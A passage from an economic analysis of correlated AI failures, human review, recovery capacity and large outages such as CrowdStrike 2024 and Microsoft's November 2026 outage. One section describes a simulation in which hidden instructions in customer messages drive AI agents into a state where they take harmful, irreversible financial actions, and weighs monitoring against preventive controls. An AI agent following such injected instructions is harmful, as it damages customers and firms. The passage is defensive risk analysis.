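where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. For p = 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33. A shock that is exceeded with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has s = 3.09. If r is 0.2, the term s√r is 1.38, so the numerator is −0.94. Dividing by √0.8, which is 0.89, gives −1.06, and Φ(−1.06) is about 15%.

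| Correlation between scores | Share failing in the median year | In a 1-in-100 year | In a 1-in-1,000 year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.55 | 0.03% | 19% | 48% | 1% |

With 1,000 firms and a correlation of 0.55, hardly any firms fail in the median year, but about 480 fail in the 1-in-1,000 year. An analyst who estimated the failure rate from a few ordinary years would put it at 0.03%, too low by a factor of nearly 40, and would see no sign of the correlation.

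A bell curve fitted to the total number of failures would also understate the chance of extreme losses. In Vasicek's example, loans have a default probability of 1% and a correlation of 0.4, and the share that defaults has a standard deviation of 2.77 percentage points. Under a bell curve with that average and spread, the share exceeded only 1 time in 1,000 would be just under 10%, compared with about 32% in his model.

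The formula assumes a large number of firms, none of which dominates. For smaller groups, Vasicek suggests replacing r with r + d(1 − r), where d is the sum of the squares of the firms' shares of the total. For ten equal firms, d is 0.1, which raises a correlation of 0.2 to 0.28 and the 1-in-1,000 share from 15% to 21%. If a few large companies account for most of the AI use in an industry, its bad years will be worse than if the same number of firms had equal shares.

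### What value the correlation should have

The r in the formula is a correlation between unobserved scores. Kim and colleagues measured an agreement rate and Ross and colleagues measured a correlation between trades, but neither measure can replace r without further assumptions.

An analyst could estimate r from how often pairs of firms fail in the same year. In Vasicek's example with a correlation of 0.4, the probability that two firms both fail is about 0.087%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. When one firm fails, the other has about a 9% chance of failing too, instead of 1%. A correlation of 0.4 between scores produces a fairly weak link between failures, and detecting it would take records of many firms over many years.

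Counting suppliers does not show how correlated their errors are. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that two vendors' services may run on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other products build on), so a firm that switches from one to the other may keep the same exposure. Its example is a group of insurers whose claims forecasts all contain the same error. It proposes comparing how strongly the insurers' forecast errors depend on each other with and without a common model, and again after each insurer has trained the model further on its own claims. This comparison would show how much of the dependence a firm can remove by adapting the model.

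*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that providers maintain several model families that fail in different ways, so customers of a single provider may be less alike than they seem. But it also gives examples of shocks that affect many firms at once without any model failing. A court ruling that expands liability can raise many firms' expected losses on the same day, and unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. The release of a more capable model can also change the risks everybody faces, as the paper says Anthropic's Mythos did.

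Insurers have methods for some correlated losses, but these work poorly for automated errors. Leung and colleagues explain that a hurricane originates outside the insured firms and causes damage that rises with its measurable physical intensity. They argue that dependence on a few foundation models creates correlation in a different way. A faulty model update has no obvious equivalent of wind speed from which an insurer could predict the number of claims.

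### When correlation raises the expected loss

The average is 1% in every row of the table. If the harm from each failure doesn't depend on how many other firms fail, the expected loss is also the same in every row, and correlation only changes how the loss is spread over time. Correlation raises the expected loss when total harm grows faster than the number of failures.

Suppose harm is proportional to the square of the share of firms that fail. If 1% fail every year, the yearly harm is proportional to 0.01², or 0.0001. If 10% fail one year in ten and none fail in the other years, the average share is still 1%, but the average harm is proportional to 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001, ten times as much. In Vasicek's example with a correlation of 0.4, the same rule makes the average harm about 8.7 times as large as it would be with independent failures.

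The square is a convenient choice, but limited review capacity has a similar effect. A team of reviewers might be able to examine 50 suspect decisions a day and catch 80% of the errors among them. If there are ten errors a day, two escape. If instead 100 errors arrive together one day in ten, the team examines 50 and misses ten of those, and the other 50 are never reviewed. Sixty errors escape that day, an average of six a day over the ten days. That is three times as many as before, although the average number of errors is the same.

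Under the square rule, human checks reduce harm by a larger percentage than the share of failures they catch. If reviewers at every firm catch 80% of failures, the share of firms failing in the bad year drops from 10% to 2% and the harm drops by 96%. Removing all the checks would therefore multiply the harm by 25. This assumes that reviewers catch as many failures in a bad year as in any other. They may catch fewer, because a plausible mistake by a shared model will look plausible to all of them. If they catch only 20% of the shared failures, 8% of firms still fail and the harm drops by 36%.

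Correlation can also lower the expected loss. If diagnosing a fault cost $1m, ten unrelated faults a year would cost $10m to diagnose. If 100 firms instead had the same fault one year in ten, a single diagnosis would serve them all, at an average of $100,000 a year. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* makes this argument for common models, since every insurer that adopts the provider's corrected version benefits. It adds that a common model spreads development costs across its users.

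A common model may also be more reliable than the separate ones it replaces, because more people use it and report its faults. Whether that is enough to offset the harm from simultaneous failures depends on how fast harm grows with the number of firms failing at once. Under the square rule, a common model that makes 10% of firms fail together one year in 100 does the same average harm as separate models that make 1% of firms fail every year. The average number of failures must therefore drop by 90% just to keep average harm the same. If harm were proportional to the number of failures, any drop in the average would reduce it.

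### A simulation of AI agents under attack

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) combines correlation among one firm's losses with correlation between firms. Both authors work for the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They stress that they chose all the numerical inputs for illustration and did not fit them to any real deployment. Their dollar figures show how the parts of the model interact and are not forecasts.

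One model of expected loss from a single AI agent multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", the number of accounts, records or systems it can reach. A simulation of the model covered 500,000 episodes, each a customer session in which the agent can take up to 12 consequential actions. In 3% of episodes, something hostile, such as a hidden instruction in a customer's message, puts the agent into an adverse state. The chance of a financially harmful action then rises from 0.4% to 18% per step, the recoverable fraction of a loss falls from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grows two and a half times. Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action rises from about 5% to 91%.

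Multiplying the separate averages of the three terms gives an expected loss of $838 per episode. The true average in the simulation is more than twice that, $1,775, because the terms are all high in the same episodes. In a simpler, invented example, attackers target one session in ten. An ordinary session has a 1% chance of an error that costs $1,000, and an attacked session has a 50% chance of an error that costs $10,000. Across all sessions, the average chance of an error is 5.9% and the average cost is $1,900, which multiply to $112. The correct expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 × $1,000 plus 0.1 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $509.

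Srivastava and Sah's formula avoids this mistake if the analyst uses it as they define it, with severity averaged over harmful cases only. In the invented example, most harmful cases are attacks, and the average severity is about $8,630. Multiplying that by 5.9% gives the correct $509. An analyst who took the error rate from routine tests and the severity from a general estimate of the cost of errors would get the lower answer.

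The simulated losses are also uneven. The 1-in-100 loss per episode is $16,764, and the 1-in-1,000 loss is $373,084, about 210 times the average. Of the worst 1% of episodes, 98% were in the adverse state. The average loss across that worst 1% (the expected shortfall) is about $166,000, so those episodes account for about 94% of the total loss. A firm that tested the agent only in ordinary conditions would miss nearly all of the total loss.

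Nagaraj and Lee include human review in the simulation. Reviewers look at the most suspicious actions first and block 90% of the harmful ones they examine. Their capacity is limited, so they examine a smaller proportion when many actions look suspicious at once. Even with as much review as the simulation allows, an irreversible transfer gets through in about 0.066% of episodes, or about 660 times a year at a million sessions a year. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only preventive measures, which make the transfer impossible for the agent, can remove this risk.

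In the paper's formal proof, the same conclusion follows largely from assuming that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That assumption is reasonable when reviewers read a log afterwards, but less so when a person must approve a transfer before the bank sends it. Nagaraj and Lee themselves recommend separate confirmation of large irrevocable payments. An approval that the agent cannot bypass is both a human check and a preventive measure, so their result supports such approvals more than it supports monitoring.

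### Buffers for common failures

In a separate exercise, Nagaraj and Lee consider only recoverable losses, which average $59 per agent. They calculate the financial buffer each agent would need at the 99% level, meaning a buffer sized for the worst 1% of cases.

| Arrangement | Buffer per agent | Buffer for 256 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent covered separately | $2,245 | About $575,000 |
| 256 independent agents covered together | $153 | About $39,000 |
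| 256 agents on a common model, covered together | $782 | About $200,000 |

Pooling independent agents reduces the buffer by 93%, because a bad outcome for one agent usually coincides with ordinary outcomes for the rest. When the agents share a model, pooling reduces the buffer by 65%, leaving it about five times as large as for independent agents. The difference comes from the correlation between the agents' adverse states, which Nagaraj and Lee set at 0.55.

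The extra $629 per agent leaves the expected loss unchanged at $59. Somebody must keep that money available, but doing so costs much less than $629 a year. If the 256 agents belong to different firms, an insurer or a government would have to do the pooling. An external cost arises when nobody sets the money aside and the losses in a bad year fall on customers and creditors.

When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between firms' errors from 0.55 to 0.80, a single agent's losses stayed within all of the per-episode limits they had set. Raising the chance of a harmful action by half pushed losses past almost all of those limits. A firm that monitors its own agents will therefore react to a higher error rate but not to a higher correlation with other firms' errors.

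Adding more agents does not help beyond a certain point. Nagaraj and Lee also analyse an all-or-nothing shock, such as a faulty update that hits every user of a model, and show that for a very large group

*expected shortfall per agent = shock loss × shock probability ÷ tail fraction + average own loss*

provided that the shock is no more likely than the tail fraction. Suppose a common fault costs each agent $1m and occurs with a probability of 3%, while unrelated errors cost $150,000 on average. The expected loss is $180,000 per agent. The expected shortfall in the worst 5% of cases is $1m × 0.03 ÷ 0.05 plus $150,000, or $750,000, and no increase in the number of agents brings it down. Without the common fault, both figures would be $150,000.

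### Agents that react to each other

Agents also affect each other directly, for example when one acts on another's output. In another model, Nagaraj and Lee increase each agent's harm by a fraction L of the average harm at the other agents. The average harm becomes 1 ÷ (1 − L) times as large, so it doubles at L = 0.5. This feedback raises the expected loss even when harm is proportional to the number of failures, which correlation alone does not do.

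The feedback can also produce correlation between agents that run on entirely different models. Suppose each agent alone would cause $100 of harm on average, and agents defer to each other more when markets are under stress, with L rising from 0.2 to 0.6. The average harm per agent is $125 in calm conditions and $250 under stress, however many agents there are. Requiring firms to buy from different AI suppliers would not reduce this correlation, because it comes from agents deferring to each other more under stress.

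When a fault or an intrusion spreads from agent to agent, how far it spreads depends on the average number of other agents each affected agent passes it to. In a large random network, an outbreak dies out if this number is below one. By the paper's formula, a major outbreak reaches about 18% of agents if the number is 1.1 and 80% if it is 2. In the latter case, splitting the network into 16 isolated blocks limits an outbreak that starts in one block to 5% of all agents, but an attacker who can start one in every block still reaches 80%.

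### One firm's marginal external cost

When a firm weakens its checks, the extra harm to others depends partly on when its extra failures happen. Under the earlier square rule, with 1,000 firms and total harm of $10bn if all of them fail, 100 failures do $100m of harm and one more adds about $2m. The same failure in a year with no others does $10,000 of harm. We assume that the firm itself always bears $10,000 and outsiders bear the rest.

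Suppose 100 firms fail together one year in ten and none fail in other years. One firm drops a check, which causes it one extra failure per century on average. An extra failure in a bad year costs others $2m. If the firm uses the common model and the extra failure always falls in a bad year, the external cost is $2m ÷ 100, or $20,000 a year. If it uses an unrelated system, the failure has only a one-in-ten chance of falling in a bad year, so the external cost is $2,000 a year. The firm's failure rate and its own losses are the same in both cases, but the external cost is ten times higher with the common model.

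Nagaraj and Lee derive a firm's effect on others for failures that spread through a network. Each firm chooses what fraction of its own baseline risk to prevent, and further prevention becomes steadily more expensive. A compromise at one firm can spread to the firms it connects to and from there to others. Each link multiplies the effect by a number t below one, so a direct neighbour counts as t and a firm two links away as t². Adding these up over every path to every other firm gives the firm's reach. If the firm prevents a little less, its neighbours' risks rise in proportion to the reach, and hence, per unit of prevention given up,

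*marginal external cost = loss per compromise × baseline risk × reach to other firms*

Suppose a compromise costs each affected firm $10m, the baseline risk is 5% a year and t is 0.12. Firm A connects to B and C, and B connects to D. A's reach is 0.12 for B, plus 0.12 for C, plus 0.0144 for D, or about 0.25. If A reduces its prevention by ten percentage points, its own expected loss rises by $50,000 a year and the other firms' combined expected loss rises by about $12,700.

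The proportions change in a larger network, such as Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative network of 200 firms, each connected to six others on average, with the same t. The average reach is 0.72 through direct links and 2.47 through all paths. With the $10m loss and 5% risk from the previous example, a ten-point reduction in prevention at an average firm costs that firm about $50,000 a year and the others about $124,000. The external share of the added loss is about 71%, but counting only direct connections would give about 42%.

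When a firm decides how much risk to prevent, it counts the harm that returns to it through the network but not the harm to others. With the paper's parameters, the average firm prevents about 13% of its baseline risk, although preventing about 43% would be best for the group. Requiring each firm to prevent the amount that is best for the group would lower expected harm by 39%.

In this model, a firm's best choice does not depend on what its neighbours do. In some other theories of security, firms invest more if they expect others to, so getting them to agree on a higher standard might be enough. Here each firm would want to return to its old level of prevention after agreeing, whatever the others did, so the agreement would need enforcement, or somebody would have to cut the connections. This conclusion assumes that risks add up along the paths. If a firm's own prevention were worthless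 whenever its neighbours were careless, its choice would depend on theirs.

The calculation counts only losses at other firms in the network, so including losses to customers and the public would raise the external share. The calculation also treats every firm as equally exposed and every link as equally strong, whereas a real estimate would need the value of t for each link. Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating such quantities from actual deployments as an unsolved problem.

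Deliberate attacks create an external cost even between firms whose only connection is that they use the same AI model. In the paper's model of attackers, an AI model with more users is a more rewarding target, so the probability of an attack rises with the number of users. With the illustrative parameters, each user adds one in 2,000 to that probability. With 200 users the probability is 10%, and if an attack costs each of them $1m, each has an expected loss of $100,000. When one more firm adopts the AI model, the probability rises to 10.05%. The new firm has an expected loss of $100,500, and the other 200 firms lose an extra $500 each, or $100,000 together, so about half of the added loss is external. The total expected loss grows roughly with the square of the number of users, because each new user increases both the number of victims and the probability of an attack.

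## Outages and the value of being able to recover

Correlated errors determine how many organisations fail together, but the loss also depends on how long they stay down and how much work they can still do. Both depend on recovery capacity, which is the people, skills, tools and procedures that keep work going and restore service when an automated system fails. An organisation that drops its human checks tends to lose some of this capacity too. The best evidence on its value comes from large outages of software, communications and electricity. As far as anyone has established, AI did not cause these outages, but customers who lose a service face much the same problem whatever the cause.

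### The value per year

Recovery capacity is worth the loss that it avoids:

*yearly value = outages per year × (loss per outage without the capacity − loss per outage with it)*

If losses build up at a steady rate, the loss from each outage is

*loss per outage = loss per hour × hours × share of the work that stops*

Suppose a sector loses $10m an hour when its automated systems fail, and they fail for 48 hours once every five years. If nobody can take over, each outage costs $480m. If the sector keeps enough skilled staff to halve the outage and do 40% of the work by hand, the loss is $10m × 24 × 0.6, or $144m. The staff save $336m per outage, or about $67m a year.

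Halving the outage's duration would save $240m, and doing 40% of the work by hand would save $192m. Doing both would save $336m, less than the $432m sum, because manual work adds nothing in the hours when the system is already running again. An analyst who values the repair team and the manual fallback separately and adds the results would get $86m a year instead of $67m.

At $100,000 a person, $67m would pay for about 670 people employed only for outages. They would probably also catch errors on ordinary days, which would be an additional benefit.

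### Why firms keep too little of it

If firms in the sector bear 30% of the loss from an outage and their customers bear the rest, the retained staff are worth $67m a year to society but only $20m to the firms. The firms would lay them off if keeping them cost $40m.

Firms can save money by sharing specialists, since most need help only occasionally. This works well when failures are independent. Suppose ten firms use the same contractor, whose one team takes 12 hours to restore a firm. If all ten fail at once and the team restores them one at a time, the first is down for 12 hours and the last for 120, with an average of 66. A firm that plans its recovery from past outages, when it failed alone, will therefore expect 12 hours of downtime, less than a fifth of the average when all ten fail together.

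The same example shows why a firm undervalues a team of its own. If one of the ten hires its own team, its expected downtime in a common failure falls from 66 hours to 12, a saving of 54 hours. The other nine move up the contractor's queue on average and save a combined 54 hours, so half the benefit goes to firms that paid nothing. If the firm lends its team out after finishing its own repair, the other nine save 246 hours and receive 82% of the benefit. The firm could charge for the loan, but it can't easily count on a price agreed during a crisis when setting next year's budget.

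A contractor's engineers may also know a firm's systems less well than the people who built them. According to The A.V. Club's *AWS outage puts a spotlight on Amazon's AI-related layoffs*, some commentators blamed Amazon's slow repair of a 2025 cloud outage on the loss of such knowledge, though nobody knows how fast the departed engineers would have fixed it.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. Quartz's *The CrowdStrike tech outage cost the biggest companies more than $5 billion* explains that a bug in CrowdStrike's testing software had let the update through. Microsoft counted 8.5 million crashed devices, which Doan and Day (2024) report was less than 1% of all Windows machines. But hospitals, banks and airlines owned many of the crashed devices.

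CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages. A supplier that first sends an update to a few machines and waits can stop the release if those machines crash. Had the first stage contained 1% of the devices, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. As with Knight Capital's router, an automatic rule could have stopped the release as well as a person could. Millions of machines crashed within 90 minutes, according to Semafor's *CrowdStrike’s IT outage costs companies over $5B* (2024), and CrowdStrike promised staggered releases afterwards.

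Withdrawing the update did not fix the machines that had already crashed. They kept restarting in a loop, and TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions* says that the repair required physical intervention. All the affected organisations needed these repairs in the same week. If each device took a technician 15 minutes, the whole repair would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 working years.

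The best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure. It estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, lost $5.4bn excluding Microsoft, including $1.94bn in healthcare, $1.15bn in banking and $860m in airlines. CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company* reports that Parametrix monitored the service status of 6,000 technology businesses, which gives it better information than most on who was down and for how long. Its dollar estimates still depend on assumptions about what an hour of downtime costs each company.

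The estimate covers direct losses of revenue and gross profit. It leaves out lost productivity and damage to reputation, as AccuWeather's *We finally know what caused the global tech outage* notes, and losses to everyone outside the Fortune 500, including patients and stranded passengers. Parametrix's chief executive gave Reuters a worldwide figure of about $15bn, or roughly $1,800 per crashed device. TechEconomy reported an early estimate of $1bn from Anderson Economic Group, a Michigan consultancy that specialises in the cost of strikes and other disruptions. Differences in scope alone cannot easily explain such a wide gap.

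Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, which Cybersecurity Dive attributes to large retentions and low policy limits. Most of the loss therefore stayed with CrowdStrike's customers and their own customers, none of whom had decided how CrowdStrike would release its updates. CrowdStrike's market value fell by more than $20bn within days, according to Quartz, which is more than Parametrix's estimate of worldwide losses. But a fall in market value reflects lower expected earnings, including from sales that investors expect the company to lose to rivals, and it does not compensate hospitals or other customers for their losses.

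The same fault cost some customers more than others. Delta Air Lines was still dealing with cancelled flights days later, when most of its competitors had largely recovered. Analysts cited in Fortune (2024) pointed to Delta's larger number of seats per aircraft, which left more passengers to rebook, and its mix of aircraft types, which made rebooking them harder. Neither factor has much to do with computers, and an airline that has restarted every machine still has crews and aircraft in the wrong cities. The formula therefore has to count hours until work is back to normal, which can be long after the system is restored.

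### The outages of November 2026

Staged release did not prevent the next very large outage. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's e-mail service and the office products that depend on it failed around the world. Microsoft traced the failure to a defect in an update to its gateway servers, which direct traffic to those services. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft had released the update gradually from July and seen no problem for more than three months. Its load tests had mostly used older machines with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was less severe.

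Two other conditions exposed the defect. About 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason, and about 15 hours before the outage an automatic system had moved traffic from Microsoft's meeting software, Teams, onto the same gateways. When servers began to fail, their connections moved automatically to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that barriers meant to confine a failure to one group of servers did not work.

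The service was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 on Friday. According to the timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft took three hours to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers rather than a surge in traffic. Another 12 hours passed before engineers began to reverse the faulty change on part of the capacity. They needed most of the remaining nine hours to bring servers back in groups, because each had to go through five steps, including two restarts.

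If better diagnosis had halved the 12 hours, the outage would have been a quarter shorter, but the loss could have fallen by much more than a quarter because service would have returned at about 5 a.m. on Friday in New York, before most Americans started work.

On that Friday, 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours after its communications network became unstable. According to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*, the contractor L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. The FAA had not confirmed this, and L3Harris had a stake in the explanation because it had been doing the installation work.

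Many people suspected AI, but Microsoft said that its outage was unrelated to AI, and its incident report ruled out the use of AI tools. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, warned against blaming AI for a series of outages that week, which did not appear to have a single cause. It added that some of them, including outages at banks, followed a rush of security patches for flaws that AI had discovered. Such a rush could also cause more outages by leaving firms less time to test patches, but this differs from an AI system making an unchecked mistake. None of the November losses belongs in an estimate of harm from missing checks on AI, though they are useful for estimating the cost of an hour without a service.

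Anderson Economic Group estimated the costs at roughly $7bn for the Microsoft outage and $1.9bn for the flight stoppage. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports these estimates and compares them with nearly $10.7bn in today's money for the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada.

The $7bn estimate depends mostly on how many people the firm counted. Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft* reports that about 430 million people use the affected products, but the firm assumed most suffered only inconvenience. It counted up to 26 million users on Thursday and 51 million on Friday as losing enough work to matter. That makes 77 million user-days at an average of about $91 each. At the same $91, counting a tenth of all users on each day would give $7.8bn, and counting a quarter would give $19.6bn. Patrick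 Anderson, who runs the firm, called the figure a starting point. He said it could rise if Microsoft had to refund subscriptions, but refunds would only transfer money from Microsoft to its customers.

The estimate for the flight stoppage has a firmer basis. *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* (Mathews, 2026) describes how Anderson Economic Group compared delays and cancellations from Friday to Monday with historical daily averages and priced only the excess. Most loss figures lack such a baseline. Cancellations cost passengers almost $1.6bn, mainly in time, hotels and meals, and delays cost them $378m. The calculation leaves out the airlines' losses. Haber's *Microsoft ve ABD uçuş krizinin faturası ağırlaştı!* cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that four large carriers lost $345m in pre-tax profit. Adding this to the $1.9bn total for passengers could count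 some fares twice, because Anderson Economic Group valued an abandoned trip at its price, and an airline that refunds the ticket loses the same money.

The whole $1.9bn is a cost external to the FAA and its contractor. The stoppage lasted under five hours, but the excess disruption lasted four days.

Other firms reached very different figures for the Microsoft outage.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
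|---|---|---|
| Kovrr | Lost working hours and productivity worldwide | About $16bn |
| Anderson Economic Group | Lost productivity worldwide | About $7bn |
| Kovrr | Insured losses | Up to $700m |
| Morningstar DBRS | Insured losses | $300m to $500m |
| CyberCube | Insured losses | Under $100m, with a cautious ceiling of $350m |

The insured losses are small partly because policies exclude so much. Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026) reports that some policies cover only malicious attacks, and that others pay only after a waiting period of four hours for small companies and 12 or more for large ones. According to CafeF's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* (2026), CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, thought that firms had also limited their claims by switching quickly to other ways of communicating, which would have reduced the losses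 themselves.

### Working without the system

In that outage, people often fell back on the telephone. Some workers called each other or walked over to a colleague's desk, as Chicago Crusader's *Microsoft restores Outlook, Teams after daylong global outage* describes, and others went home early. Small businesses had more trouble reaching their customers. British hospitals fared worse, cancelling operations even though some staff used paper records, and urgent referrals for suspected cancer were disrupted. A call can quickly replace an e-mail, but there is no equally quick substitute for a referral system that carries thousands of patients' details.

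The flight stoppage is a more dramatic example of capacity that worked. The network was unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, and about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that controllers and pilots brought them down safely with the radar and radio channels that still worked. The $1.9bn is the cost of the failure with those people in place. The formula requires the cost without them, which nobody has estimated. Most outage figures likewise include only the loss that remained after people had done what they could, so an organisation that copes well appears to have had little at stake.

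Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, comes closer to providing a comparison. In March 2019 criminals encrypted files on its network and demanded a ransom, which the company did not pay. Its smelters kept producing, with more manual work than usual. About a week later, by the company's account, its extruded aluminium division was running at 70% to 80% of normal, except for the building systems unit, which had almost stopped. The company estimated the cost of the first full week at 300 to 350 million kroner, then about $35m to $40m, mostly in the extrusion division.

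If losses are proportional to missing production, a plant running at 75% loses a quarter of what it would lose at a standstill, so the ability to work by hand avoids three times as much as the company reports losing. Differences between units may not reflect how well their staff were prepared, because a unit that stopped may have depended more on computers for its orders and designs. The workers at Hydro also still knew how to run the machines themselves. A firm that has automated judgement as well as paperwork may have no comparable backup.

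Chatbot bans and outages offer a direct way to measure dependence on AI, because people lose access for reasons unrelated to their own work. Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people regaining access rather than learning to work without it.

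*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a later paper by the same economists, analysed a larger sample and reached a less alarming result. After the ban, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The fall of a half is therefore a poor guide to the share of work that stops. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading dropped during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news. Investors were evidently using the chatbot, but a missed trade is not necessarily a loss to anyone except the broker.

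OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so everyone in the Italian sample had been working without it five months earlier. An outage today would affect people who have relied on it for several more years, some of whom have never done the job any other way. If skills fade with disuse, as the Polish endoscopists' results suggest they might, estimates from 2023 will be too low for later outages. The AI-dependency losses that Allianz categorizes separately would then grow even if systems failed no more often.

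### How economists value lost electricity

The Brattle Group's *Economic Cost of the August 14th 2003 Northeast Power Outage* (2003) says that electricity companies have studied the value of reliability to their customers since the early 1970s, and that regulators often require such figures before a utility invests in its network. The usual measure is the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each kilowatt-hour they wanted but could not get.

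One way to estimate the cost of a power outage is to describe an interruption of a given length, season and time of day to customers, and ask what it would cost them or what they would pay to avoid it. Lineweber and McNulty used a business survey for *The Cost of Power Disturbances to Industrial & Digital Economy Companies* (2001). A survey can pick up spoiled materials and restart costs that no national statistics record, but the answers are guesses about an event that may not have happened, and respondents may overstate their losses if they want someone else to pay for a more reliable supply.

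The other method divides output by electricity use. If a region produces $1bn of goods and services a day from 200 million kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour supports $5 of output. An outage that cuts supply by 50 million kilowatt-hours would therefore cost $250m. At a retail price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, refunding customers for the missing electricity would cover only 3% of their loss. The method takes little work and uses public data. However, it assumes that all production stops without power and that none of it is made up later, and it leaves out losses that don't reduce output, such as a household's evening without light.

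Losses also spread from one industry to another. Anderson, Santos and Haimes (2007), in *A Risk-based Input-Output Methodology*, applied a model of these links to the 2003 blackout. In such a model, each industry's shortfall equals its direct loss plus a fraction of the shortfall of every industry that supplies it. For example, suppose that transport directly loses 10% of its output, that retail loses 0.3% for each 1% that transport loses, and that transport loses 0.1% for each 1% that retail loses. The total shortfall is then 10.3% in transport and 3.1% in retail, even though retail had no direct loss. Fixed fractions suit long interruptions better than short ones, because a shop with stock can wait a day for a delivery.

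Anderson Economic Group originally estimated that the 2003 blackout cost about $6.4bn in 2003 prices, the middle of a range, or $10.7bn after adjusting for inflation. The original estimate consisted of $4.2bn in lost income for workers and investors, $1bn to $2bn in costs to utilities, $380m to $940m in lost or spoiled goods, and up to $100m in extra government spending. Estimates based on the amount of undelivered electricity were similar, at $7bn to $10bn in 2003 prices.

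A rough check makes these figures look plausible, if slightly high. Gongloff (2003), in *What the economy didn't need*, reports that the blackout affected 50 million people. The American economy produced about $10tn a year, or around $4.7bn a day for every 50 million people. The $4.2bn of lost income is therefore about nine-tenths of a day's output for everybody affected, though many had power again by the following afternoon. The economist Mark Zandi, quoted in OODA Loop (2003), compared blackouts to snowstorms that leave no measurable trace in the year's statistics. His comparison is compatible with a real loss of $6.4bn, which would be only 0.06% of annual output.

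Zandi's comparison also shows that ranking November's outages against the 2003 blackout can mean little, because the figures count different losses. The blackout figure includes spoiled food and utilities' repair bills, the Microsoft figure includes lost office work, and the flight figure includes holidaymakers' time, which is not part of national output. Valuing leisure in all three would presumably raise the blackout figure most, since 50 million people lost power.

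Some of this experience transfers to AI services. The price of a subscription, like the price of a kilowatt-hour, is a poor guide to the cost of losing service. That cost also varies greatly between customers. *Understanding the cost of power interruptions to U.S. electricity consumers*, by Kristina Hamachi-LaCommare and Joe Eto of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that interruptions cost the country about $80bn a year. EC&M attributes $57bn of this to commercial customers, some $20bn to industry and only $1.5bn to households. An average cost per user of an AI service would hide a similar spread. Even though electricity is metered, Hamachi-LaCommare and Eto cautioned that the data were too thin for certainty.

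Other parts of the method for valuing power cuts transfer badly to AI outages. Hardly anything replaces electricity at short notice, but a person or another supplier's model can do some of what an AI service does, so dividing a firm's output by its AI use would overstate the loss. An estimate that assumes substitutes are available could understate the loss if they fail at the same time. The Microsoft outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic, so a firm that planned to switch from Microsoft's assistant to one of theirs might have found that one impaired too. Few firms have lost their AI systems for two days, so they have less idea of the cost than power customers, who have lived through interruptions. An AI service can also return wrong answers while appearing to work, and a power cut has no equivalent to this.

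Surveys of digital outages already produce very large totals. *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026), by Oxford Economics and the software company Splunk, puts the total at $600bn, based on a survey of 2,000 executives at the world's 2,000 largest companies. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) gives the average as $300m a company each year, which implies the same total. Reaching it would take about 86 outages a year the size of Microsoft's in November, at $7bn each. The survey also counts fines, ransoms and small failures that never make the news, so its total and the Microsoft figure don't directly conflict. But Splunk sells tools for detecting outages, and executives who count every consequence they can think of will include some work that was delayed rather than lost.

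### Postponed work and long outages

The main reason to doubt a high estimate is that some work was delayed rather than lost. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that no e-mail was lost in November, because Microsoft's systems queued the messages and delivered them afterwards. Andrea DeField, a lawyer quoted by Infobae, asked whether companies had lost revenue or only received it later. A shop that sells through promotional e-mails may have lost sales for good, while an accountant who sent a report late, on Monday, lost little unless a deadline had passed. If people later did 60% of the work counted in Anderson Economic Group's $7bn, the loss would be $2.8bn plus the cost of the overtime and weekend work needed to catch up.

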